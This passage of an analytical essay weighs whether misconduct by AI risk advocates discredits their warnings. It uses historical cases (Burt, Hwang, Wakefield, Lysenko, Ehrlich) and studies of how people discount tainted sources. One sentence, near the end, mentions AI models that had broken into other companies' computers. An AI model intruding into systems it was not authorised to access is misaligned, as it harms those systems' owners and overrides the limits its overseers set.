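The women who spoke to TIME partly blamed the way EA mixes work, housing and romance. Other close-knit groups have similar difficulties, and Wise mentions religious denominations, open-source programmers and live-action role-players as communities that have had to set up ways of dealing with them. But a commenter who also campaigned for animals and the environment thought EA did worse than those movements, and many more readers agreed than disagreed. If the commenter is right, life in an idealistic community doesn't fully explain EA's problems.

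#### Data that would tell them apart

Each cause predicts something different, so researchers could separate them with the right comparisons:

| Comparison | If beliefs are the cause | If the movement attracts risky people | If group living and weak oversight are the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same people before and after they join | Misconduct rises as they become more committed | It was already high before they joined | It rises when they move into shared houses or badly run organisations |
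| Believers who live and work elsewhere | High | High, if they are the same sort of people | Normal |
| Similar houses and start-ups with no interest in AI | Normal | Normal, unless they attract the same sort of people | High |
| The same organisations after they get independent oversight | Little change | Little change, unless they start screening people | Falls |

Misconduct may have more than one cause, and the causes may strengthen each other. Someone inclined to break rules might do so only if he also has a theory that excuses it and nobody is checking the accounts.

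The amount of data needed depends on the offence. If 2 in 10,000 people in the general population committed some serious crime, and 5 in 10,000 AI risk advocates did, researchers would need about 61,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is several times Young's highest estimate of EA's membership. For fraud and murder, there will probably never be enough data to tell whether the rates differ, so people will have to rely on what investigators learn about each offender's motives.

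For harassment, by contrast, a survey of about 430 people in each group would have the same chance of detecting the gap if 5% of people in comparable workplaces experienced it each year and 10% of people in AI safety did. The survey would have to use the same questions for both groups, cover the same period, and include people who had left, since those treated worst are the most likely to have left.

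## What happened to other causes whose advocates misbehaved

Earlier causes give some idea of how often a cause with disgraced advocates turns out to be mistaken, which even an exact rate of misconduct among AI risk advocates couldn't show. For each cause, it helps to ask what the misconduct was, whether it affected the evidence, and what people not involved in it later found.

### Scientific claims that survived

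#### Cyril Burt's twins

Cyril Burt was an eminent British psychologist who argued that intelligence is largely inherited. His best-known evidence came from identical twins raised in different homes, who share their genes but not their upbringing. If the twins' homes are no more alike than two homes chosen at random, the correlation between their IQ scores directly estimates heritability, the share of the variation in IQ that is associated with genetic differences. Burt reported a correlation of 0.771 for 21 pairs in 1955 and the same correlation for 53 pairs in 1966.

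In 1974, three years after Burt died, the psychologist Leon Kamin pointed out how unlikely it was that Burt's IQ correlation for separated twins would stay the same to three decimal places as he added more twins. The journalist Oliver Gillie then failed to trace two of Burt's supposed collaborators. Some psychologists still defend Burt or blame carelessness, and his notes no longer exist to settle the matter. Nobody can rely on his numbers either way, so whether he cheated or was hopelessly careless makes little difference to anyone who wants to know about IQ.

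Thomas Bouchard and colleagues at the University of Minnesota started again with new twins, testing them for a week at a time. In *Sources of human psychological differences* (1990), they attributed about 70% of the variation in IQ to genetic differences, not far from Burt's 77%. By then they had measured the IQs of 48 pairs of identical twins raised apart, according to the science writer Matt Ridley.

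The Minnesota study has been criticized too. In *A Reevaluation of the 1990 "Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart"*, Joseph (2022) objects that Bouchard's team left out the IQ correlations for fraternal twins raised apart, the intended comparison group. Other twin researchers dispute his analysis. But the case for some genetic influence doesn't depend on separated twins. *The Genetic and Environmental Origins of Learning Abilities and Disabilities* gives average IQ correlations of 0.86 for identical twins and 0.60 for fraternal twins. Identical twins share essentially all the genes that vary between people and fraternal twins share about half, so doubling the difference between the correlations gives a rough heritability of 52%. Burt's general claim therefore survived, but his figure was probably too high.

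#### Hwang Woo-suk's stem cells

In 2004 and 2005 Hwang Woo-suk, a cloning researcher at Seoul National University, reported in *Science* that his team had cloned human embryos and taken stem cells from them. The second paper described 11 sets of cells matched to particular patients. A university panel concluded in January 2006 that Hwang's team had fabricated the data and had no cloned human stem cells. Hwang had also lied about using eggs from junior members of his laboratory. *Science* retracted both papers, and a court later convicted Hwang of embezzlement and of breaking South Korea's bioethics law.

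In 2013 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon got stem cells from cloned human embryos, which Hwang had falsely claimed to have done. Readers soon found duplicated images in the team's paper, as they had in Hwang's, which the team blamed on errors made in a hurry. Two other groups removed most of the doubt in 2014 by cloning embryos from adults' cells and getting stem cells from them.

Hwang had claimed that cloned human stem cells were possible and that he had made some. Only the second claim was false. Between 2006 and 2013, a sensible outsider would have returned to the view that was reasonable before Hwang published. Researchers had cloned sheep and several other mammals, so cloning would probably work with human cells too, but nobody had shown it. The panel that investigated Hwang also confirmed that he had cloned a dog, so his results had to be checked individually even after he was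 caught cheating.

#### The climate scientists' emails

In November 2009 someone hacked the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit, which keeps one of the main records of global temperature, and put more than 1,000 of its emails online. In the most notorious, the unit's director, Phil Jones, mentioned a "trick" to "hide the decline". Temperatures estimated from certain tree rings declined after about 1960, while thermometers showed warming. For a graph on the cover of a 1999 report, Jones had joined thermometer readings to the tree-ring estimates without making this clear.

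Several inquiries found no fabrication. The most thorough, led by the former civil servant Muir Russell, said in July 2010 that the scientists' rigour and honesty were not in doubt. But it also called the 1999 graph misleading and criticised the unit for a consistent lack of openness. Britain's information regulator had already said that the university mishandled requests for data. These faults were real, and one affected how the unit presented its evidence, but they were much less serious than fabrication.

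Russell's team also tested the temperature record. They downloaded publicly available readings from weather stations, wrote their own program in less than two days and found much the same warming trend. Berkeley Earth, a project led by the physicist Richard Muller, did a more extensive check. Muller had publicly doubted the quality of the existing records, and some of his funding came from a foundation set up by Charles Koch, whose companies refine oil. His team used records from more than 36,000 stations and found that the land had warmed by about 0.9°C between the 1950s and the 2000s, which closely matched the earlier groups' results. In 2012 Muller announced that he had been wrong to doubt global warming and that people were almost entirely the cause.

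Berkeley Earth's methods and motives were more independent than its data, since it used many of the same thermometer readings as others had. Even so, the people most likely to expose an error had looked for one and confirmed the warming, whatever effect the emails had on public opinion.

### Claims that fell with their advocates

Andrew Wakefield, a British doctor, published a paper in *The Lancet* in 1998 about 12 children with bowel disease and developmental disorders, mostly autism. The paper suggested a link between these conditions and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. The journalist Brian Deer later discovered that lawyers preparing to sue vaccine makers had paid Wakefield more than £400,000, and that the case histories in the paper didn't match the children's medical records. In 2010 Britain's General Medical Council found Wakefield guilty of dishonesty and struck him off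 the medical register, and *The Lancet* retracted the paper.

By then, research had already contradicted Wakefield's claim that vaccination caused autism. A Danish study of 537,000 children in 2002 found no higher rate of autism among those who were vaccinated. A larger Danish study in 2019 followed 657,461 children, of whom 6,517 developed autism. The rate among vaccinated children was 0.93 times the rate among the others (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02). Someone who ignored every story about Wakefield's character and read only the 2002 study would have reached the right answer eight years before he lost his licence. Exposing the fraud mainly explained why his study of 12 children had suggested a link that the Danish studies did not find.

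The Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko did more damage because he could stop others from checking his claims. He rejected genetics and taught that plants pass on changes they acquire during their lives, and that farmers could therefore quickly train crops to suit a new climate. He had Stalin's support. In 1940 the police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist and a critic of Lysenko, and Vavilov died in prison in 1943. In 1948 Lysenko announced that the Communist Party had approved his views, and universities dismissed geneticists who disagreed.

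Soviet biologists then mostly agreed with Lysenko in public, but this was no evidence that he was right, because they would have agreed either way. Geneticists abroad kept working, and their results contradicted him. In 1965, after the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev fell from power, a commission examined Lysenko's experimental farm and found that he had misreported its results. Biologists have since found that parents can pass on some chemical changes to DNA that leave its sequence unchanged, but these don't support his claims about retraining wheat.

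### The population scare

The warning about overpopulation is the closest parallel to the case for AI risk. An articulate scientist extrapolated from rapid growth to forecast mass death, and the forecast came with proposals that many people now find appalling. Because the forecast concerned the future, no one could check it by repeating an experiment.

#### What Ehrlich predicted

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, wrote the first draft of *The Population Bomb* with his wife, Anne, in about three weeks. The book, published in 1968, stated that "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" in the 1970s and that "nothing can prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate". Smithsonian Magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* reports that Ehrlich later described the grimmest passages as scenarios, and the book did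 call its scenarios only possibilities. But Ehrlich was less careful in 1970, when he told CBS News that "sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come", by which he meant that the planet could no longer support humanity.

Famines in the 1970s killed four to five million people, according to a count by the economist Stephen Devereux that Smithsonian Magazine cites. War caused most of those deaths. If "hundreds of millions" means at least 200 million, the forecast was at least 40 times too high. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality*, which covers famines that killed more than 100,000 people, estimates about 130 million deaths between 1870 and 1970 and fewer than 9 million between 1970 and 2022. It also reports that famine deaths have risen again in the past few years.

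Ehrlich was wrong about food and births. Kovarik (2026), in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, credits the Green Revolution, which brought high-yielding wheat and rice to poorer countries. Breakthrough Journal's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India* reports that Indian farmers learned to grow three times as much wheat and twice as much rice on the same land. This change had already begun when Ehrlich's book came out. India harvested about 16.5 million tonnes of wheat in 1968, up from a previous record of about 12 million.

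Fertility also fell. De Silva and Tenreyro (2017) found that within five decades most countries had converged on a rate just above two children per woman, despite big differences in income and education. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) adds that in more than half of all countries fertility is now too low to keep the population steady, and that the United Nations expects world population to peak at just over 10 billion around 2080.

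Ehrlich never accepted that he had been badly wrong. He said in 2009 that the book had been "way too optimistic", because it hadn't allowed for problems such as climate change. He had some support from Norman Borlaug, a leader of the Green Revolution, who called the new crops a temporary reprieve in his 1970 Nobel lecture and thought population control was essential too. Critics often cite a bet that Ehrlich lost to the economist Julian Simon, whom he had to pay $576.07 because the prices of five metals fell during the 1980s. The bet is weaker evidence than the famine figures because, as Kovarik notes, the prices had risen in earlier decades and rose again in the 1990s, so the result depended partly on when the bet started.

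#### Sterilization in India

In June 1975 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency after a court overturned her election. Her government suspended civil liberties, and her son Sanjay led a drive to sterilize people, mostly poor men. Officials had quotas to fill, and they withheld salaries, food rations and medical care from people who couldn't produce a sterilization certificate. In some places the police rounded men up.

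An official inquiry under Justice J. C. Shah later collected the figures, which India's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Data on Sterilization* (2025) sets out:

| Year | Government target | Sterilizations |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–76 | 2,485,000 | 2,624,755 |
| 1976–77 | 4,255,500 | 8,132,209 |

Delhi performed 138,517 sterilizations in the second year, nearly five times its target. The inquiry received reports of 1,774 deaths linked to the operations and 548 complaints that officials had sterilized unmarried people. Some accounts give a total of about six million because they count only men. Ideas for India puts the number of men sterilized in 1976–77 at 6.2 million. The official figures don't separate forced operations from voluntary ones, so nobody knows how many people in either year had a free choice.

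Ehrlich had supported this kind of policy in print. *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck*, a post by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, quotes *The Population Bomb* on a proposal to sterilize all Indian men with three or more children. Ehrlich wrote that the United States should have offered helicopters, surgical instruments and doctors, and added, "Coercion? Perhaps, but coercion in a good cause." Smithsonian Magazine says that he didn't advocate the brutality of the actual programmes. That is a weak defence, because it is hard to see how anyone could sterilize millions of unwilling men without brutality.

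But Alexander goes too far when he writes that Ehrlich's ideas led to several million forced sterilizations. The campaign for population control in India was much older than Ehrlich's book. Prakash traces Indian interest in population control to the 1930s in *The Emergency Package* and describes how the Ford and Rockefeller Foundations became involved in the 1940s and 1950s. Ehrlich helped make coercion respectable abroad, but Indian officials with quotas and emergency powers had their own reasons for using it.

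#### Was the coercion a clue?

The cruelty of India's sterilization campaign was not evidence about harvests, though someone reading the news in 1976 might have wondered whether a theory with such results could be right. A policeman who dragged a man off a bus to meet a sterilization quota knew nothing about wheat yields, and he would probably have done the same if the famine forecast had been correct. The sterilizations would still have been wrong in that case, so their wrongness doesn't depend on the later fall in famine deaths.

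The support for coercion was more informative about the forecast for births. Forcing people to have fewer children seems necessary only to someone who thinks they won't choose to. The writer Stewart Brand, a former student of Ehrlich's, told Retro Report that the movement had a "tragic frame", the assumption that people would go on reproducing until disaster struck. The forecast of endless growth and the call for compulsory sterilization both rested on that false assumption.

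In *Population policy*, Sen (1997) compared India with China, and Indian regions with one another. He concluded that giving young women more power to decide, for example through literacy and jobs, lowers birth rates more securely than coercion does, and often much faster. Within India, women's education explains differences in fertility better than falling poverty or men's literacy do.

Coercion worked badly even as a way to slow population growth. Gulhati wrote in *India's Population Policy* that the Emergency had been a major setback for family planning. India's population still grew by about a quarter between 1971 and 1981, from 548 million to 683 million. That growth doesn't prove that the operations prevented no births, because even if each of the 10.8 million operations had prevented one birth by 1981, the population would have been only about 1.6% smaller.

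The abuses were a separate wrong, but the arguments for them relied on a premise that deserved checking. A critic in 1970 could have asked Ehrlich why he was so sure that people wouldn't have smaller families voluntarily. A critic can reasonably ask the same kind of question about proposals for drastic action on AI. If an advocate wants a government to threaten airstrikes on data centres, the critic can ask whether the forecast of disaster depends on the assumption that companies, voters and regulators won't respond in milder ways, and what evidence supports that assumption.

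Defenders of Ehrlich sometimes say that people averted the disaster by listening to the warning. This could be partly true of the long-run fall in births. De Silva and Tenreyro describe a global programme, inspired by fears of a population explosion, that widened access to contraception and promoted smaller families, and they think it probably contributed a good deal to that fall. But the defence can't explain why the 1970s went better than Ehrlich expected. Preventing a birth in 1975 would have saved very little food by 1979, and plant breeders had developed the new wheat before he published. AI risk advocates may one day make a similar defence if nothing terrible happens, and people will have to test it the same way, by asking what the warnings changed and whether the change came in time.

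### Slavery and votes for women

Some causes with violent advocates, such as abolition, were mainly moral. In 1856 John Brown and his followers took five pro-slavery settlers from their homes in Kansas at night and killed them. Three years later he led a raid on the federal arsenal at Harpers Ferry, Virginia, hoping to arm a slave revolt. The first person his men killed was Heyward Shepherd, a free Black railway worker. Virginia hanged Brown in December 1859, and many white Southerners took the raid as proof of what abolitionists really wanted.

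The case against slavery rested on what it did to about four million people, not on Brown's judgment or honesty. Those who had escaped could describe it firsthand. Frederick Douglass, the most famous of them, had refused to join the raid because he thought it would fail. Brown's conduct was relevant to whether anyone should follow him, but someone could condemn the killings in Kansas, think the raid foolish and still see that slavery was monstrous.

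The British suffragettes of the Women's Social and Political Union smashed windows, burned empty houses and planted bombs, most intensively between 1912 and 1914. One bomb wrecked a house under construction for David Lloyd George, the chancellor of the exchequer. Opponents presented the violence as a sign that women were too emotional to vote. The union stopped its attacks when war broke out in 1914. Parliament gave the vote to most women over 30 in 1918 and extended it to women on the same terms as men in 1928. Historians still disagree about whether the bombs hastened or delayed women's suffrage.

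No experiment could test whether women deserve the vote, but opponents of women's suffrage also made predictions that people could check, such as that it would ruin family life or good government. Women had been voting in New Zealand since 1893, and neither had collapsed there. The case for prioritizing AI risk also combines moral judgments and factual claims. Its moral part, that it would be terrible if everyone died and wrong to expose people to that danger without their consent, is no weaker because a donor stole money. Its factual part still needs evidence, which the example of abolition can't supply, because slavery plainly existed in 1859, whereas people disagree about whether an AI catastrophe will ever happen.

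Moral causes with lawbreaking advocates can also lose. Carry Nation, an American temperance campaigner, became famous around 1900 for smashing saloons with a hatchet. The United States banned alcohol in 1920 and repealed the ban in 1933. Few people now cite her as evidence that those who break the law for a cause are eventually vindicated.

### What predicts survival

Sorting the scientific claims and forecasts by whether the misconduct corrupted the evidence doesn't separate the true ones from the false ones:

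| | Independent work supported the claim | Independent work contradicted it |
|---|---|---|
| **Misconduct corrupted the main evidence** | Burt on inherited intelligence; Hwang on human stem cells | Wakefield on MMR; Lysenko on heredity |
| **Misconduct left the main evidence alone** | The climate scientists on warming | Ehrlich on famine |

When evidence is corrupted, there is good reason to discard it and to be somewhat less confident in the claim. But other people settled each question by checking whether they got the same answer with their own data or methods. This is partly true by definition, because a scientific claim survives when people who check it keep finding that it holds. It is useful to find out, before the answer is known, whether anyone is able to check.

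The quality of the checking varied a lot. Muller's confirmation was persuasive because he had expected to find problems. Mitalipov's single paper had flaws of its own, and it took two more teams to make the result secure. The Danish researchers had national health records covering almost every child, so they didn't need Wakefield's cooperation. Soviet geneticists knew enough to refute Lysenko but weren't free to do so.

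The wait for independent results also varied. About two years passed between the leak of the climate emails and Berkeley Earth's first results, seven between Hwang's exposure and the Oregon paper, and 16 between Kamin's criticism of Burt and the Minnesota article. Until such results arrive, the reasonable course is to rely on evidence the disgraced person had no part in producing. For AI, that evidence is much stronger on what the systems can do and whether they misbehave than on whether they will cause a catastrophe.

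People can test parts of a forecast about the whole world early, even though they can't rerun the whole thing. In 1968, a reader of *The Population Bomb* could look up that spring's Indian wheat harvest, though they couldn't know how many people would starve in 1977. Parts of an AI forecast can also fail early. If AI systems became far more capable, and researchers who were free to publish kept finding that the systems accepted correction even when it meant giving up their goals, the argument for catastrophe would lose one of its main steps.

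### How people choose their examples

These cases are famous and hand-picked. Defenders of AI risk advocates will tend to think of Brown and the climate scientists, while critics will think of Ehrlich and Lysenko. Three days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) answered him with a list of failed alarms, including Ehrlich's famines and President Jimmy Carter's 1977 remark that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the next decade. Carter had said this would happen if demand kept growing by 5% a year, but demand didn't keep growing at that rate. The editorial also quotes a climate change warning that humanity had five years to stop using fossil fuels, which is not a prediction that everyone would be dead in five years.

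Ben Recht, who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting, makes a more careful comparison in *The Doom Franchise* (2026). He places AI doom forecasts in a tradition that runs from Ehrlich to *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study that used a computer model to warn of collapse. In both, he says, exponential curves and simulations make fear seem objective. But he admits that climate activists, with whom he has more sympathy, use similar language. If warnings about AI sound like both a forecast that failed and one well supported by evidence, their language can't show which they will turn out to be.

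Hindsight makes the successful causes look more obviously right than they did at the time. Everyone now knows that slavery was wrong, so Brown seems like a violent man with a sound cause, but many respectable people in 1859 thought his cause was dangerous. Most of these analogies are persuasive because we know how the causes were later judged, which people living through a dispute don't know.

Forgotten causes are a bigger problem. Suppose 100 causes have had a disgraced advocate, and 20 of those causes were right. Suppose also that people remember half of the right causes, because those won and got into schoolbooks, but only a tenth of the wrong ones. They would then remember ten right causes and eight wrong ones. Anyone judging by the remembered causes would conclude that a cause with a disgraced advocate is right 56% of the time, rather than 20%. The bias may be reversed for predictions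 of disaster, because a failed prediction that England would no longer exist by 2000 makes a better story than a warning that officials heeded.

People also remember the misconduct itself unevenly, which is the main subject of Alexander's essay. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, wanted it to be voluntary, but University College London took his name off a building in 2020 to show its repugnance for his eugenic theories. Ehrlich endorsed compulsory sterilization and went on to win the Crafoord Prize, a MacArthur fellowship and election to the Royal Society. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a tribute to him on 18 November 2026. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, complains that the tribute gave his most influential book a single paragraph and put "failed predictions" in quotation marks. Someone listing causes with disgraced advocates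 from memory would probably include eugenics and might well leave out environmentalism.

In Alexander's essay, a dialogue, one speaker suggests treating environmentalism as a big tent that holds both terrible and valuable ideas. The other replies that some ideas have led to atrocities so often that people should keep well away from them. Alexander sides with the first speaker, at least on speech and belief, because a society that stops people from discussing an idea can no longer find out that stopping them was a mistake. The distinction between a movement's terrible and valuable ideas also helps with the examples. Ehrlich's failure counts against forecasts of famine and against forcing people to have fewer children, but it has very little bearing on whether lead in drinking water is harmful.

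A fairer comparison would choose cases by a rule that ignores how they turned out. A researcher might take every scientist whom a formal inquiry found guilty of misconduct between 1970 and 2010, and check whether later work supported each one's main claim. To study warnings, the researcher might list every bestselling book since 1945 that predicted millions of deaths by a stated date. That list could include correct predictions of floods, epidemics and famines, but not a correct prediction of human extinction.

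## How people react to news of misconduct

Independent researchers took two to 16 years to find out whether Burt, Hwang and the climate scientists had been right. Most people decide much sooner, often while the scandal is still in the news. Ideally, they would discount an advocate's claim only to the extent that the misconduct makes the advocate less reliable on that subject. Experiments suggest that people do this to some extent, but also penalise offences unrelated to the claim and ignore some failings that matter.

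### Fraud, flaws and sloppiness

Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, asked 439 American college students to rate scientific claims on a six-point scale from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose". The researchers had invented the claims or chosen obscure ones, so that nobody would already have firm views. One was that a chemical in foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Each student saw six such claims alone and six followed by a sentence attacking the study, the scientist or both. The instructions told students to rate the truth of the claim, not the scientist. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 199 adults from 39 states, aged 23 to 83. Support fell by these amounts, in points on the scale:

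| What participants learned | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist had faked data in that study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The scientist had faked data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
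| Other researchers thought the scientist sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

In both experiments, the effects of the flaw, the two kinds of fraud and the conflict of interest didn't differ reliably from one another. The effects of a poor degree and a sloppy reputation were too small to distinguish from zero. Barnes and colleagues had instead expected fraud in the study itself to do the most damage, a flaw the next most, and purely personal attacks the least.

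Participants knew nothing about each claim except that a scientist had made it. If an earlier fraud and a missing control group each make the scientist's word worthless, belief in the claim should fall by about the same amount in both cases, even if people can tell a good objection from a smear. That would also explain why fraud in the scientist's study lowered belief no more than an honest flaw did. The researchers didn't measure what participants would have believed if no scientist had made the claim, so it isn't clear whether people discounted it too much.

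The reaction to conflicts of interest is harder to defend. Adults reacted about as strongly to news that the manufacturer had paid a consultant for eight years as to proven fraud. Such a consultant may well be biased, but most paid consultants don't fake data. Ignoring sloppiness also looks like a mistake, because an honest scientist can still be wrong if she is careless. The participants had some excuse, since an official ethics committee had found the fraud, while the sloppiness was only other people's opinion. Barnes and colleagues suggest that attacks on a scientist's honesty or motives may work better than attacks on ability. If so, the public will react strongly to news about who pays AI risk advocates and hardly at all to news that they are bad at forecasting.

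Bhatia and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, give a more flattering account of how people reason. They measured how far attacks on someone's character changed people's beliefs, and found that people were "extremely sensitive to the epistemic relevance of evidence". Some theorists think that people follow rules of argument much like a court's rules of evidence, so an attack that breaks the rules should leave belief unchanged. Earlier experiments seemed to support this, but they had only asked people how reasonable such attacks were. Bhatia and Oaksford doubt that jurors can ignore a witness's bad character when a judge tells them to. The public probably can't ignore who is giving the warning about AI either, even if the advocates' defenders ask them to.

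### Whom scholars stop citing

None of the attacks on Barnes's invented scientists concerned their private lives. *Citation penalties following sexual versus scientific misconduct allegations* (Maimone, Appel and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens to citations of real scholars' work after accusations unrelated to their research. The study covered 31,941 publications by 172 scholars. Fifteen had been publicly accused of sexual misconduct, 15 had been accused of scientific misconduct such as faking data, and 142 similar scholars had faced neither accusation. The study compared citations from up to ten years before each accusation with those from the three years after it, adjusting for the usual growth of citations over time.

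After accusations of sexual misconduct, each of the accused scholars' publications lost about two citations a year compared with those of similar scholars. After accusations of scientific misconduct, the estimated loss was 0.74 a year, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from no loss. The 95% interval for that estimate runs from roughly 2.1 fewer citations a year to 0.6 more, so the loss could have been as large as the one for sexual misconduct.

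Across all publications, the difference in lost citations between scholars accused of sexual misconduct and those accused of scientific misconduct wasn't statistically significant, since a gap that large would turn up by chance about 15% of the time. Among publications with seven or fewer authors, where readers are more likely to notice the accused person's name, accusations of sexual misconduct clearly reduced citations more. The researchers chose seven because it was close to the average number of authors, but they hadn't registered their analysis in advance, and the sample had only 30 accused scholars. They conclude that the penalty for sexual misconduct is at least as large as the penalty for scientific misconduct.

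Academics predict that they would do the opposite. Maimone and colleagues asked 240 of them to choose between citing two equally relevant papers, one by someone accused of sexual harassment and one by someone accused of faking data. Of these, 85% said they would rather cite the alleged harasser. That is the right choice if only the evidence matters, because faked data could make the paper worthless and harassment couldn't. Either academics don't know how they behave or they don't like to admit it, though the people surveyed weren't necessarily the ones who had stopped citing the accused. The researchers also asked 231 people outside academia to compare the two offences, and 91% found sexual misconduct more disgusting.

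A scholar may believe a paper but not cite it, because she wants to punish its author or avoid being associated with him, so citations don't measure belief. But this kind of avoidance can hurt a cause about as much as disbelief would. If officials privately accept the argument for AI risk but avoid mentioning it because of who else makes it, the argument will have less influence than it deserves on its merits.

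### Hypocrisy and hacked emails

People often tell climate researchers who urge others to use less energy that they should cut their own use first. *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2016) reports two large online surveys that tested the effect of this criticism. Each participant read one of 18 randomly assigned descriptions of a climate scientist who advised people to fly less, save energy at home and take public transport. When the description gave the scientist a large carbon footprint, participants found the scientist much less credible and were less inclined to follow the advice.

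Some of this discounting makes sense. If a scientist can't bring herself to fly less, that is evidence that flying less is hard, or that she doesn't think it matters much. But according to Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect*, people reacted more to researchers wasting energy at home than to their flying, although flying adds far more to a researcher's carbon footprint.

In a later study, the same team showed 3,600 participants one of six policy proposals, according to Indiana University's *Study shows individual climate action boosts systemic change* (2019). A communicator's large carbon footprint lowered support for the policy as well. Discounting the policy is much harder to justify, because a carbon tax cuts emissions by the same amount whoever recommends it. Attari and colleagues also found that credibility suffered much less if the communicator had since reduced their footprint.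 People who warn about AI while working for the companies that build it resemble the frequent flyer, and Coxon, who left and gave up his shares, resembles the communicator who reformed. A movement recovering from a fraud has a harder task, because it is harder to show people that accounts are honest than to show them solar panels.

The leak of climate scientists' emails in November 2009 was a test of how a scandal affects belief in a danger. Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues found that the share of Americans who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% in November 2008 to 57% in January 2010. They concluded that the affair had reduced trust in climate scientists, mainly among conservatives and people with a strongly individualistic outlook. But the Pew Research Center, asking a similar question, also found a fall from 71% to 57% between April 2008 and October 2009, before the leak.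 Much of the decline therefore probably had other causes, such as the recession or party politics.

### When an ally turns violent

Violence by some supporters of a cause can increase support for others on the same side. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about the climate. Participants supported a moderate group more when they also read about a radical group in the same movement that used tactics such as violence or destroying property. The moderates looked more reasonable by comparison, though they had done nothing differently. Radical aims without radical tactics didn't have this effect.

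This is compatible with the experiments on protest that Yudkowsky's readers discussed, in which violence slightly lowered support for a cause or made no difference. People may turn against the violent group while turning towards peaceful groups with the same cause. The petrol bomb at Altman's house could therefore have helped organisations that condemned it, if the public saw them as separate from the attacker. Critics who call the attack the natural result of an ideology are in effect telling people not to make that distinction. Simpson and colleagues described two distinct groups to their participants, but a newspaper reader may know only that someone who feared AI tried to burn down a house.

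### Effective altruism after FTX

Hardly any ordinary Americans connected the FTX fraud with effective altruism (EA), because hardly any had heard of EA. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to the movement, surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. It estimated that 12% would say they had heard of EA, but that only 1–2% could explain it even roughly. People often claim to know of things they don't, and 8% said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* argues that the same problem affects a YouGov poll in which 22% said they were familiar with the movement.

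Among the few who knew about EA, 65–70% viewed it favourably. Those who had heard of FTX gave EA an average rating of 4.4, and those who hadn't gave it 5.6. The fraud may explain the gap, but people who follow financial news might be warier of a movement like EA for other reasons. Few students seem to have connected EA with FTX. *How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023) reports a survey in the months after the collapse in which only 13 of the 233 students who had encountered EA mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried.

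Members of the movement reacted much more strongly, and mostly against its leaders and institutions. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* covers 1,312 effective altruists surveyed in December 2022. Their satisfaction with the community had fallen by about half a point on a ten-point scale, and 31% had lost substantial trust in its leaders or public figures. More than half said the crisis had given them concerns about EA's central organisations, but only 25% had concerns about its principles. Members who gave more priority to longtermist causes, which include AI risk, were less concerned about everything.

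MacAskill and other defenders would say that these members had correctly separated the people from the ideas. A critic could answer that anyone who had lost faith in the ideas was less likely to fill in a survey of effective altruists. People's behaviour gives the critic some support. New pledges to give away a tenth of one's income were running about 70% lower in 2023 than in 2022, although the movement had also lost much of the money it used for recruitment. Rethink Priorities' *Updates on community health survey results* reported that, in a later survey, trust in the main organisations was slightly lower still and 46% of members wanted the community to change more than it had.

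The 2023 roundup of surveys mentions a claim that people who work in policy were unusually alarmed by FTX. Its compilers found this plausible, though one of them guessed that effective altruists in policy overestimate how much outsiders care about the movement's dramas. If the claim is true, it could matter more than the national poll results. A few hundred officials, donors and researchers have far more influence over AI safety than the public does, and national polls include almost none of them.

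### Polls during the attacks on EA

By September 2026, far more people had reason to have heard of effective altruism, since the Pentagon was posting slogans against it. There were signs of worry about AI before then. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June in which 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% called AI one of their two most important issues. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), written for Pew in August, reports that concern had been growing for years, especially about jobs.

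Polls taken during and after the attacks also found that the public was worried about AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. At the end of that month, 86% of respondents in the Quinnipiac University Poll supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In October, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control. If the administration hoped to ease these worries by discrediting EA, it had not clearly succeeded.

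Yet these polls can't show how the attacks affected opinion, let alone how the misconduct did. Coxon's resignation, Amodei's call to slow down, the fall in chip stocks and the official campaign all happened within a few weeks, after a summer in which AI models had broken into other companies' computers. Worry about AI might have risen faster if nobody had heard of Bankman-Fried. The officials also talked mainly about ideology, so even a clear reaction to their campaign wouldn't have been a reaction to fraud or violence.

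The pollsters also asked different questions, so the 27% who thought extinction likely in June and the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk in September don't show that fear doubled. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compares five surveys and shows how much the results depend on the answers offered. When Pew offered a middle option between excitement and concern, 37% took it and only 9% said they were more excited than concerned. All five surveys still found more people negative about AI than positive, so wording doesn't explain the overall negativity.

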